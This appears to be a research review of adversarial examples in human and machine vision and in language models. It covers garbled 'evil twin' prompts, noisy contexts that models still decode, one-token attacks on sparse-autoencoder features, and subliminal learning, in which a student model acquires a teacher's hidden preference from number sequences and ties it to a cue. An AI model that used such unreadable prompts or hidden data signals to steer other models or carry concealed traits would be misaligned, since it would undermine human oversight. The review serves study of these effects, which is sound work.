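Suppose a perturbation makes a network label a picture of a cat as a dog. People asked to choose between the two labels might pick "dog" slightly more often than they would without it. That would show that human vision responds to something in the perturbation, but not that anyone sees a dog. If people called the picture a dog without prompting, their label would match the network's, but the network might still ignore changes that matter to people, such as removing the head from a picture of a dog. To match closely, people and the network would have to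 ignore the same changes as well as respond to the same ones.

### A glimpse of a perturbed picture

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that limited further processing. People pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", and the perturbation pushed each picture towards the wrong one. The team built the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, and gave the networks a first stage that blurs the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 on a 255-point scale. People can notice changes of this size on a screen, but they generally still recognise the original animal when they have time to look.

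A perturbation could cause mistakes just by degrading the picture, so as a control the team turned each one upside down before adding it. This keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) estimates the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently from the same data, since the two studies have the same number of participants in every group.

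The control isn't perfect, because an upright perturbation might hide the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog. Another of Elsayed's tests avoids this problem by showing people a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards either "cat" or "dog" with a budget of 40/255. People had to choose between those two answers, and they chose the target more than half the time in all three groups of categories. Hiding parts of an aeroplane wouldn't favour either animal, so the perturbation must have contained something that people associate with the target.

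### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran's team then used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, and let people look for as long as they liked. Each person saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named category. Both versions shared the photograph's obvious content, so people couldn't use it to choose between them.

In one of these experiments, with 389 participants, the team perturbed one version of a picture towards a category such as "cat" and the other towards one such as "truck". They sometimes asked which version was more cat-like and sometimes which was more truck-like. People's choices changed with the question, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain them.

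The effect was small. At a budget of 2, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, while a network that the team hadn't used to build the perturbations made it on 85.3%. If someone follows the perturbation on a fraction q of trials and guesses on the rest, the expected share of predicted choices is

$$0.5 + \tfrac{q}{2}$$

Under this simple model, q is 0.04 for people and 0.71 for the network. The human effect grew with the budget and averaged about 6 points above chance across all four budgets. But when people classified single perturbed pictures, they made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16.

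Small perturbations therefore do affect people, but it is less clear whether people respond to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Perturbations built to fool several networks may contain faint traces of visible features, as Goh found for some perturbations built against a single network. A further experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues is consistent with this. People preferred perturbations made with a network based on self-attention, the mechanism in transformers, to those made with a convolutional network, and the preferred perturbations contained more edges. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistics of natural images, which could include faint edges as well as patterns nobody can describe.

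### Guessing a network's label

Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) tested whether people can work out how a network labels a strange picture. Most of the experiments used "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. In one experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns and, for each, chose between the network's label and another pattern's label, picked at random. They chose the network's label 74% of the time.

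For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
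| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Any of 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Name the network's wrong answer for an altered digit | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |

In the two experiments with 48 labels, people counted as agreeing with the network more than chance if they matched it on at least two of 48 pictures, and so did half of those who matched it on one. By this method, about 45% of people would count as agreeing with the network even if they chose labels at random. All 335 people in these experiments agreed with the network on fewer than half the pictures.

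The average is a better measure of the similarity between people and networks, but it is still well above chance in several rows. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour or shape. To test this, they offered people alternative labels that could also fit the picture. For a fluorescent orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten pictures, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were plausible and 49.8% when they were random, compared with 25% for guessing.

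The researchers chose these alternatives by eye to be tempting, so agreement was bound to fall somewhat. But the network had picked "volcano" with over 99% confidence from a thousand labels, including the tempting ones. The cues people could see were therefore not enough to single out the network's answer. In another experiment, the team made new static images that fooled networks, and people didn't match any of them to its label more often than chance.

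Forced-choice tests also make weak impressions hard to interpret, because someone who recognises nothing must still answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with a "Cannot tell" button, which helps separate recognition from lucky guesses.

These results provide little evidence about faint patterns in photographs, since most of the pictures weren't photographs with small changes. The altered digits were closer to that case, but the attack had changed up to 14% of their pixels, and average agreement was only about five percentage points above chance. The experiments with fooling images mainly show that networks combine some cues people can see with others that people don't use.

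### Perturbations made with robust networks

The gradients of robust networks tend to follow visible parts of the picture, as Tsipras and colleagues observed, so perturbations made with these networks often look less like noise. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019) is one of several papers suggesting that attacks on robust networks change things people recognise. But a picture that looks meaningful to a researcher who knows the target might not look that way to anyone else.

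Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine animal categories. The perturbations came from a standard ResNet50 and three robust ones. When limited to a Euclidean norm of 30, perturbations from a robust network stopped people from choosing the original category about 90% of the time. When the team aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Perturbations from the standard network had hardly any effect on people.

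A budget of 30 is large by the usual standards for attacks. Spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 values, it changes each one by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. The robust network was trained to resist changes of only 3, or about 2 per value. Gaziv and colleagues call 30 small because random changes of that size don't stop people from recognising objects, and because two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target at the same budget also had no effect, so the changes made using the robust network were unusually effective for their size at altering what people see.

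Gaziv's team conclude from the result that human vision has previously undetected weaknesses, with pictures of very different categories lying close together. Alternatively, the perturbation may have drawn enough of a cat on the dog to make "cat" a reasonable answer. It then wouldn't be adversarial, since the correct answer would have changed. Elsayed's team tried to rule this out in their own study by checking that people gave the original answer when they had time to look. Gaziv's team found similar effects at viewing times of 100 to 800 milliseconds, but this doesn't show what people would say after a long look.

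On either interpretation, people and the robust network respond to many of the same changes. People were less sensitive, typically needing a perturbation about twice as large to be disrupted as much as a second robust network. The experiment used only one network design. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that pictures made with an image generator can also influence both people and networks, so robust training may not be the only way to find changes that affect both.

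Gaziv's results differ from Veerabadran's partly because the studies used different methods. Gaziv's participants could choose the animal originally pictured, and a faint perturbation would rarely change that choice. Veerabadran's participants compared two versions of one picture, so even a very weak preference could affect their answers. Veerabadran's perturbations also had to fool several networks at once. This requirement probably excluded many patterns like those Nakkiran constructed, which affect only one network, and there is no obvious reason they would affect people.

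### Small budgets and visible changes

Tests of robustness usually assume that a change of up to 8/255 never alters the correct answer. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) questions this, based on attacks on a CIFAR-100 classifier that combines several resolutions of the same picture. When an attack within that limit succeeded, the perturbation "not infrequently" changed what people saw in much the same way as it changed the classifier's answer. This is an informal observation rather than a test with participants. If it is right, some of the errors counted against robust classifiers are reasonable answers to a changed picture. Such errors should become more common as classifiers become more like people, because fewer of the changes that people ignore will fool them.

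A change can also be visible without altering the category. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which people looked for perturbations in 50 pictures, half of them altered. They identified 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often people wrongly flagged clean pictures, because someone who flagged clean and altered pictures equally often would not be detecting the perturbations.

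The same paper compares four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. Ten people saw 40 pictures and selected the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 pictures were perturbed and everyone had to select half, so these percentages rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how often people notice the perturbations. They do show that the budget alone doesn't determine how visible a perturbation is.

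### Pictures that a network treats as the same

A network might respond to every change that matters to people in ordinary photographs, yet still treat very different pictures as equivalent. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such pictures. Metamers are inputs that differ physically but produce the same response in some system. To make one for a network, they adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at one layer as a natural photograph, much as Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt images from a network's features. All later layers then respond almost identically, so the network gives both pictures the same label.

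Any such network must be insensitive to many changes in an image. If a layer with 512 units were a linear function of 150,528 pixel values, changes in at least 150,016 independent directions would not affect its activations. People also ignore many changes, so the important question is whether they ignore the same ones as the network.

Feather's team asked about 20 people per experiment to sort pictures into 16 categories. For ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers made from early layers, which closely resemble the original photographs. They recognised fewer of those made from later layers, and their accuracy was near chance for the last layers. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely less on texture.

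Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations did not. But even after adversarial training, people recognised metamers from the late layers less well than natural photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099).

This is possible because robustness and the metamer test measure different things. Let M(x) be the pictures that someone or something can't distinguish from x, and C(x) the pictures it puts in the same category as x. The two requirements are

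$$\text{robustness: } M_{\text{people}}(x) \subseteq C_{\text{network}}(x), \qquad \text{metamer test: } M_{\text{network}}(x) \subseteq C_{\text{people}}(x)$$

A program that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust for dogs, because no change to a picture of a dog can alter its answer. But it fails the metamer test completely, since it treats a car as equivalent to a dog. A program that only copies its input passes the metamer test without recognising anything.

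Other networks also had trouble recognising a standard network's metamers, and they generally did best on the ones that people recognised best. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network. People might have similar individual blind spots, which researchers can't find without access to the brain's internal responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that such blind spots are inevitable, since changes in training and design reduced them in networks.

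### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers and people draw the boundaries between categories in the same places. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers would confidently label differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each of the 1,008 pictures.

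Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures built to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants matched a given person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed on a picture, the classifiers did no better than chance.

The design explains part of this result, because the two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers. Each person's choice therefore matched exactly one of them, and the average over all four had to be 50%. One classifier could still have scored much higher than the others, and in a simulation, a classifier whose answers matched human judgments scored about 86%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four matched human judgments much better than the others, but all four could still match them better than standard networks do.

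This problem doesn't affect the results for 17 other robust classifiers, which the team hadn't used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap might be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the team had selected pictures that robust classifiers disagree about. Among the 17, classifiers that were more accurate under attack didn't agree more with people. Adversarial training only requires a classifier to keep its answers steady when its training photographs are changed slightly, and many of the generated pictures are very different from any of those photographs.

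## Text that looks meaningless to people but works on language models

An image perturbation can be faint because a pixel value can change by as little as one step out of 255. The smallest possible change to text adds, removes or replaces a whole token, and a reader can see every such change. Elimadi avoided this problem by shifting the vectors that GPT-2 looks up for its tokens, but a user can't make that change by typing text.

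Limiting how many tokens an attack can change doesn't preserve a text's meaning the way limiting pixel changes preserves what an image shows. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the distance between two texts by the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. They assume that meaning changes roughly in proportion to this distance. But replacing "safe" with "dangerous" reverses a sentence's meaning, so a one-token attack can easily change the correct answer. A paraphrase, meanwhile, can change every word and keep the meaning.

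The nearest counterpart to an invisible perturbation is text that readers can see but whose effect on the model they can't predict.

### Garbled prompts that work like ordinary ones

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts that have nearly the same effect as ordinary ones. For each ordinary prompt p*, they collected 100 of the model's answers and searched for another prompt p that made those answers as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference between the two prompts as

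$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log P(o \mid p^*) - \log P(o \mid p)\right]$$

where o is an answer to the original prompt. The difference is zero if every answer is equally probable after both prompts.

Broadly, the program changes one token at a time and keeps the changes that bring the model's output closer to the desired one. It can't try every string, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens.

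For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a jumble of word fragments in two alphabets that still contains "of stars". Its difference from the original prompt was 4.4. GPT-4 read the same 100 answers and guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a difference of 16.3. If these figures use natural logarithms, a typical answer is about 80 times less probable after the garbled prompt than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. The gap makes sense because the search worked directly on this measure, whereas GPT-4 only guessed, and because small effects of wording add up over a long answer.

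The search also worked better when it started from ordinary words. It improved on GPT-4's guess for about 92% of prompts when it started from that guess, compared with 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

The garbled prompts transferred to other models. Melamed and colleagues made 100 of them for the model Vicuna and had GPT-4 rate the answers. Vicuna got the top rating on 71 prompts, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. Shared hidden patterns could explain this, but so could the readable words left in the prompts. The garbled version of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

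### Contexts rewritten as noise

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how much meaning such strings can carry. They shuffled the words of a short text, inserted special characters, and searched for a string that two language models could translate back into the original. One text says that Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The resulting string contains the three numbers, "seastar", "starfish" and "arms", scattered among code fragments and unrelated words such as "algebra" and "dinner".

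The models then answered ordinary questions about the noisy texts. One set had 100 texts about invented companies and people, so that models couldn't rely on facts learned in training. The other had 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems. The table shows average accuracy for five models that the team had not used in the search.

| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
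| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 54% | 27% |
| Noisy version found by the search | 80% | 54% |

The models therefore recovered 82.0% of their original accuracy on the first set and 61.6% on the second.

A model might get these results by spotting keywords. If a text contains one company name, a model asked for a company can answer without understanding anything else. Duan and colleagues included the arithmetic problems because the answers don't appear in the text. The shuffled texts are a second check. They contain all the original words, but accuracy on them was 26 to 27 points lower than on the noisy versions, so the search must have added something useful. Even so, the shuffled words were enough to answer more than half of the questions about invented facts.

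In a third check, the team kept only the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens that most affected the model, sometimes with random tokens added. The four models' accuracy on the arithmetic problems never exceeded 28%, compared with between 41% and 75% on the noisy versions. This check is weaker than it looks, because deleting tokens can remove the numbers needed to solve a problem. With 70% of the tokens, the text about Carly no longer mentions the 14 arms, so no reader could work out the total, while the noisy version keeps all three numbers.

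The team attributes the effect to a more sophisticated kind of keyword spotting. They removed one token at a time and measured how much the final layer's activations changed. The tokens whose removal caused the largest changes were usually from the original text. The activations for the noisy and original texts also became more alike as the model processed the question, which suggests that the question helps the model relate the keywords to one another. When the team barred the original words from the search, the results were much worse.

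The study did not test the noisy texts on people, so it doesn't show that people find them meaningless. Someone who saw the numbers 7, 5 and 14 near "starfish" and "arms" might also guess the answer, just as Zhou and Firestone's participants could often pick a network's label for a strange picture.

### Training on noisy instructions

The title of the study by Duan and colleagues alludes to the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples are features. One of its experiments also resembles an earlier one in which Ilyas and colleagues trained models on mislabelled perturbed images. Duan and colleagues replaced the instructions in 1,000 instruction-answer pairs with noisy versions and trained three models on the result. These models performed about as well as models trained on the readable instructions, winning 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the comparisons between them, as judged by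 another model.

The controls show that much of the models' performance came from training on the answers. On a mixed set of question-answering tests, Llama-3-8B scored 55.7% after training with readable instructions, 54.7% with noisy ones and 51.6% with none. Noisy instructions helped the much larger Llama-3-70B more, raising its score from 63.1% with no instructions to 74.8%.

The comparison with images also fails in an important way, because with fixed targets, the visible content of the images predicted the wrong labels, whereas the readable words in the noisy instructions fit the answers. To separate the influence of the readable words from that of the rest of the string, researchers would have to build strings whose readable words suggest one answer while the rest makes models give another. They could then train a new model on these strings and check whether it learns anything true.

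### Whether such prompts take a different path through the model

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) examined the internals of two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, as the models answered factual questions such as which continent a place belongs to. They compared prompts written by people with machine-generated prompts of five tokens and with sequences of five vectors that match no text. The larger model answered correctly 28.8% of the time with the prompts written by people, 46.1% with the machine-generated text and 58.0% with the vectors.

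Two prompts of the same type activated more of the same units (an overlap of 33 to 66 on a scale from 0 to 100) than two prompts of different types (13 to 26). Kervadec and colleagues also looked for units that were typical of one type and strongly affected the output. Those typical of human prompts in the smaller model responded mostly to ordinary words, and those typical of machine-generated text responded to many programming terms and symbols. The researchers suggest that only natural prompts use a genuinely linguistic circuit.

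That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In OPT-1.3b, the comparison rests on six units for human prompts and four for machine-generated text, and those four also responded to many ordinary words. The overlap between types was higher in this model than in the smaller one, so the difference may shrink as models get larger. Two inputs that look very different should also activate different units in the early layers, regardless of what happens in later layers. The study did not test human prompts with a few code fragments added, which would have been a useful control. The effect does depend on training, since machine-generated text almost never produced a right answer in models with random weights.

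These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Duan's team, because the noisy texts had to preserve a particular sentence, while Kervadec's prompts only had to produce correct answers.

The same three researchers contributed to a later study, *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), which makes machine-generated prompts seem less strange. It found 208 ten-token prompts that each made the model Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as an ordinary passage. One passage introduces a quotation from a film reviewer, and the model continues, "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The machine-generated prompt for that sentence is mostly gibberish, but it contains the word "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark.

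The team first deleted every token they could without changing the output. They could remove at least one token from about 73% of the prompts, and from those they removed an average of 2.6 of the ten tokens. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar items made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens and 24.1% of the remaining ones. Some of the gibberish is there only because the search had to produce prompts of ten tokens.

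They then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. Half of the original tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the output unchanged, while others had hundreds. Tokens with few substitutes often worked like keywords, so "Iran" could replace "Tehran". The last token could hardly ever change, and it usually led into the output as naturally as one word follows another in ordinary text. (Melamed's team had found that replacing tokens harmed garbled prompts more than natural ones, but they used a single replacement token throughout.)

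The four researchers also marked the tokens that seemed important to them. Those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so the prompts are partly readable. But the researchers had already seen the output, which a reader who saw only the prompt might be unable to predict.

If about a fifth of the tokens have no effect on the output, some of the unusual activity that Kervadec's group observed may come from those tokens. It can't all come from them, because the units typical of machine-generated prompts strongly influenced the answer. Measuring the overlap again after deleting these tokens would show how much of the difference remains.

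### Changing dictionary features with one token

So far the output stayed the same while the text became unreadable. Li and colleagues did something closer to an image attack, making one small change to a readable text and measuring what happened to its dictionary features. They used autoencoders for three language models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. In each trial, the attack could replace one token or add one at the end. They then compared the k most active features before and after:

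$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lvert I_k(z) \cap I_k(z') \rvert}{k}$$

Here I is the set of those features, z holds the original strengths and z′ the new ones.

For Gemma2-9B, the attacks reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. In attacks meant to imitate an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text. The team also tried to switch individual features on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of the features overall, and with about 90% when switching features off. They consistently failed only at switching on the features that were least active for a text, probably because some features in a dictionary never respond to anything.

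Many of these changes are obvious. In the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", the attack replaced "Depot" with a programming term, and the overlap fell to 23.8%. Some changes alter the meaning, as when "Federated sales decline in August" became "Federated defenses decline in August". A feature that responds to business should perhaps weaken in that case.

Synonyms are a fairer test of whether features follow meaning. The team had another language model replace one word with a synonym in 50 different ways, without trying to disturb the features. On average, between 66% and 73% of the active features stayed the same, depending on the model and the autoencoder. None of the individually selected features switched on or off. Some of the changes may be correct, since a feature can respond to a particular word or to formal language. But if only about 70% of the active features stay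 the same after a synonym swap, the list of active features is a poor summary of what a sentence means.

The weakness could lie in the model or in the autoencoder. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether a headline was about business. After the attacks, the probes missed this property 0 to 4.5 percentage points more often. The team concludes that the attacks barely changed the model's activations and that the autoencoder's features are fragile.

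The probes can't establish that much, because each one checks a single broad property. The activations could change a great deal in other directions while "business" remained easy to detect. Also, the autoencoder's only input is the activations, so if its features change, the activations must have changed too. The question is whether they changed enough to justify the difference in features.

The overlap measure can exaggerate a small change because it gives every active feature equal weight. Suppose two features are active at strength 5 and eight at strength 0.1. If a disturbance replaces the eight weak features with eight equally weak ones, the overlap falls to 20%. But if the feature directions are at right angles, the two strong features still account for 99.8% of the vector's squared length. The low overlap would then result from the autoencoder and the way of counting.

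But weak features can't explain everything. In one of the team's examples, only two of the five strongest features stayed in the top five after the attack, and in others a feature fell from third place to below seven-thousandth. Either the activations really changed, or the autoencoder switched to a different feature with a similar direction, which can happen when a dictionary splits a concept into many parts. Comparing the size of the change in the activations with the change caused by an ordinary edit would help distinguish these explanations. The synonym results make a switch by the autoencoder more likely, because the meaning hardly changed, but they aren't conclusive either.

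### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the sequences. The student was never told that it loved cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it said "cat" more often than it had before the training.

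This resembles the training on mislabelled perturbed images, because in both cases a second network learns something from the first that people cannot see in the training data. But the networks trained on perturbed images learned patterns that also hold in ordinary photographs, while a sequence like "845, 778, 982" does not reflect any fact about cats. The numbers carry information about the teacher, which fits Wallace's suggestion that a second network might partly reconstruct the first from its answers.

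*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to explain subliminal learning. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the few places where the teacher and the student would predict different digits. Leaving those places out of the training removed the effect. Zur and colleagues suggested that some words and numbers are entangled. A model has far more tokens than dimensions in its last layer, so the tokens' output directions must overlap, much as internal features do in superposition. If the directions for "owl" and "087" have a dot product of 0.1, moving the activations by 3 along the "owl" direction also raises the score of "087" by 0.3. This multiplies the probability of "087", relative to that of a token with no overlap, by about 1.35.

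Nief's team attributes the effect to the method of training the student. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the model's weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

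The table shows how often students based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named the teacher's favourite animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 29.3% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 2.1% |

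For most animals, the effect was strongest at a middle rank, though the best rank varied. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights. A dolphin preference did not transfer, and Llama 3.1 showed almost no effect with any of the three animals tested.

The effect also depended on the text around the numbers. During training, each sequence followed Qwen's standard opening instruction, which tells the model that it is Qwen. The rank-8 student chose cats 39.0% of the time when the test used the same instruction, but only 1.0% of the time when the instruction called it ChatGPT. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when Nief and colleagues applied the learned addition only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and most of it vanished when they applied the addition everywhere else. The student had therefore learned to produce the preference in response to a particular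 cue.

These experiments are good evidence that subliminal learning is fragile in the open models, but "artifact" may be too strong. Cloud's group found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the explanation applies to them. The effect's failure to appear when all the weights were trained could also depend on the settings. Nief's team tried several optimisers and batch sizes but lists only one learning rate, and a rate that suits training a small set of added weights may not suit training a whole model.

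The training method also can't be the source of the information. The strength of the effect varied much more with the random seed used to generate the numbers than with the seed used to train the student, so some sets of numbers evidently carry a stronger signal than others. A student can fit the teacher's digits by acquiring the preference that shaped them or in another way, such as by memorising the sequences. The rank of the addition seems to influence which happens.
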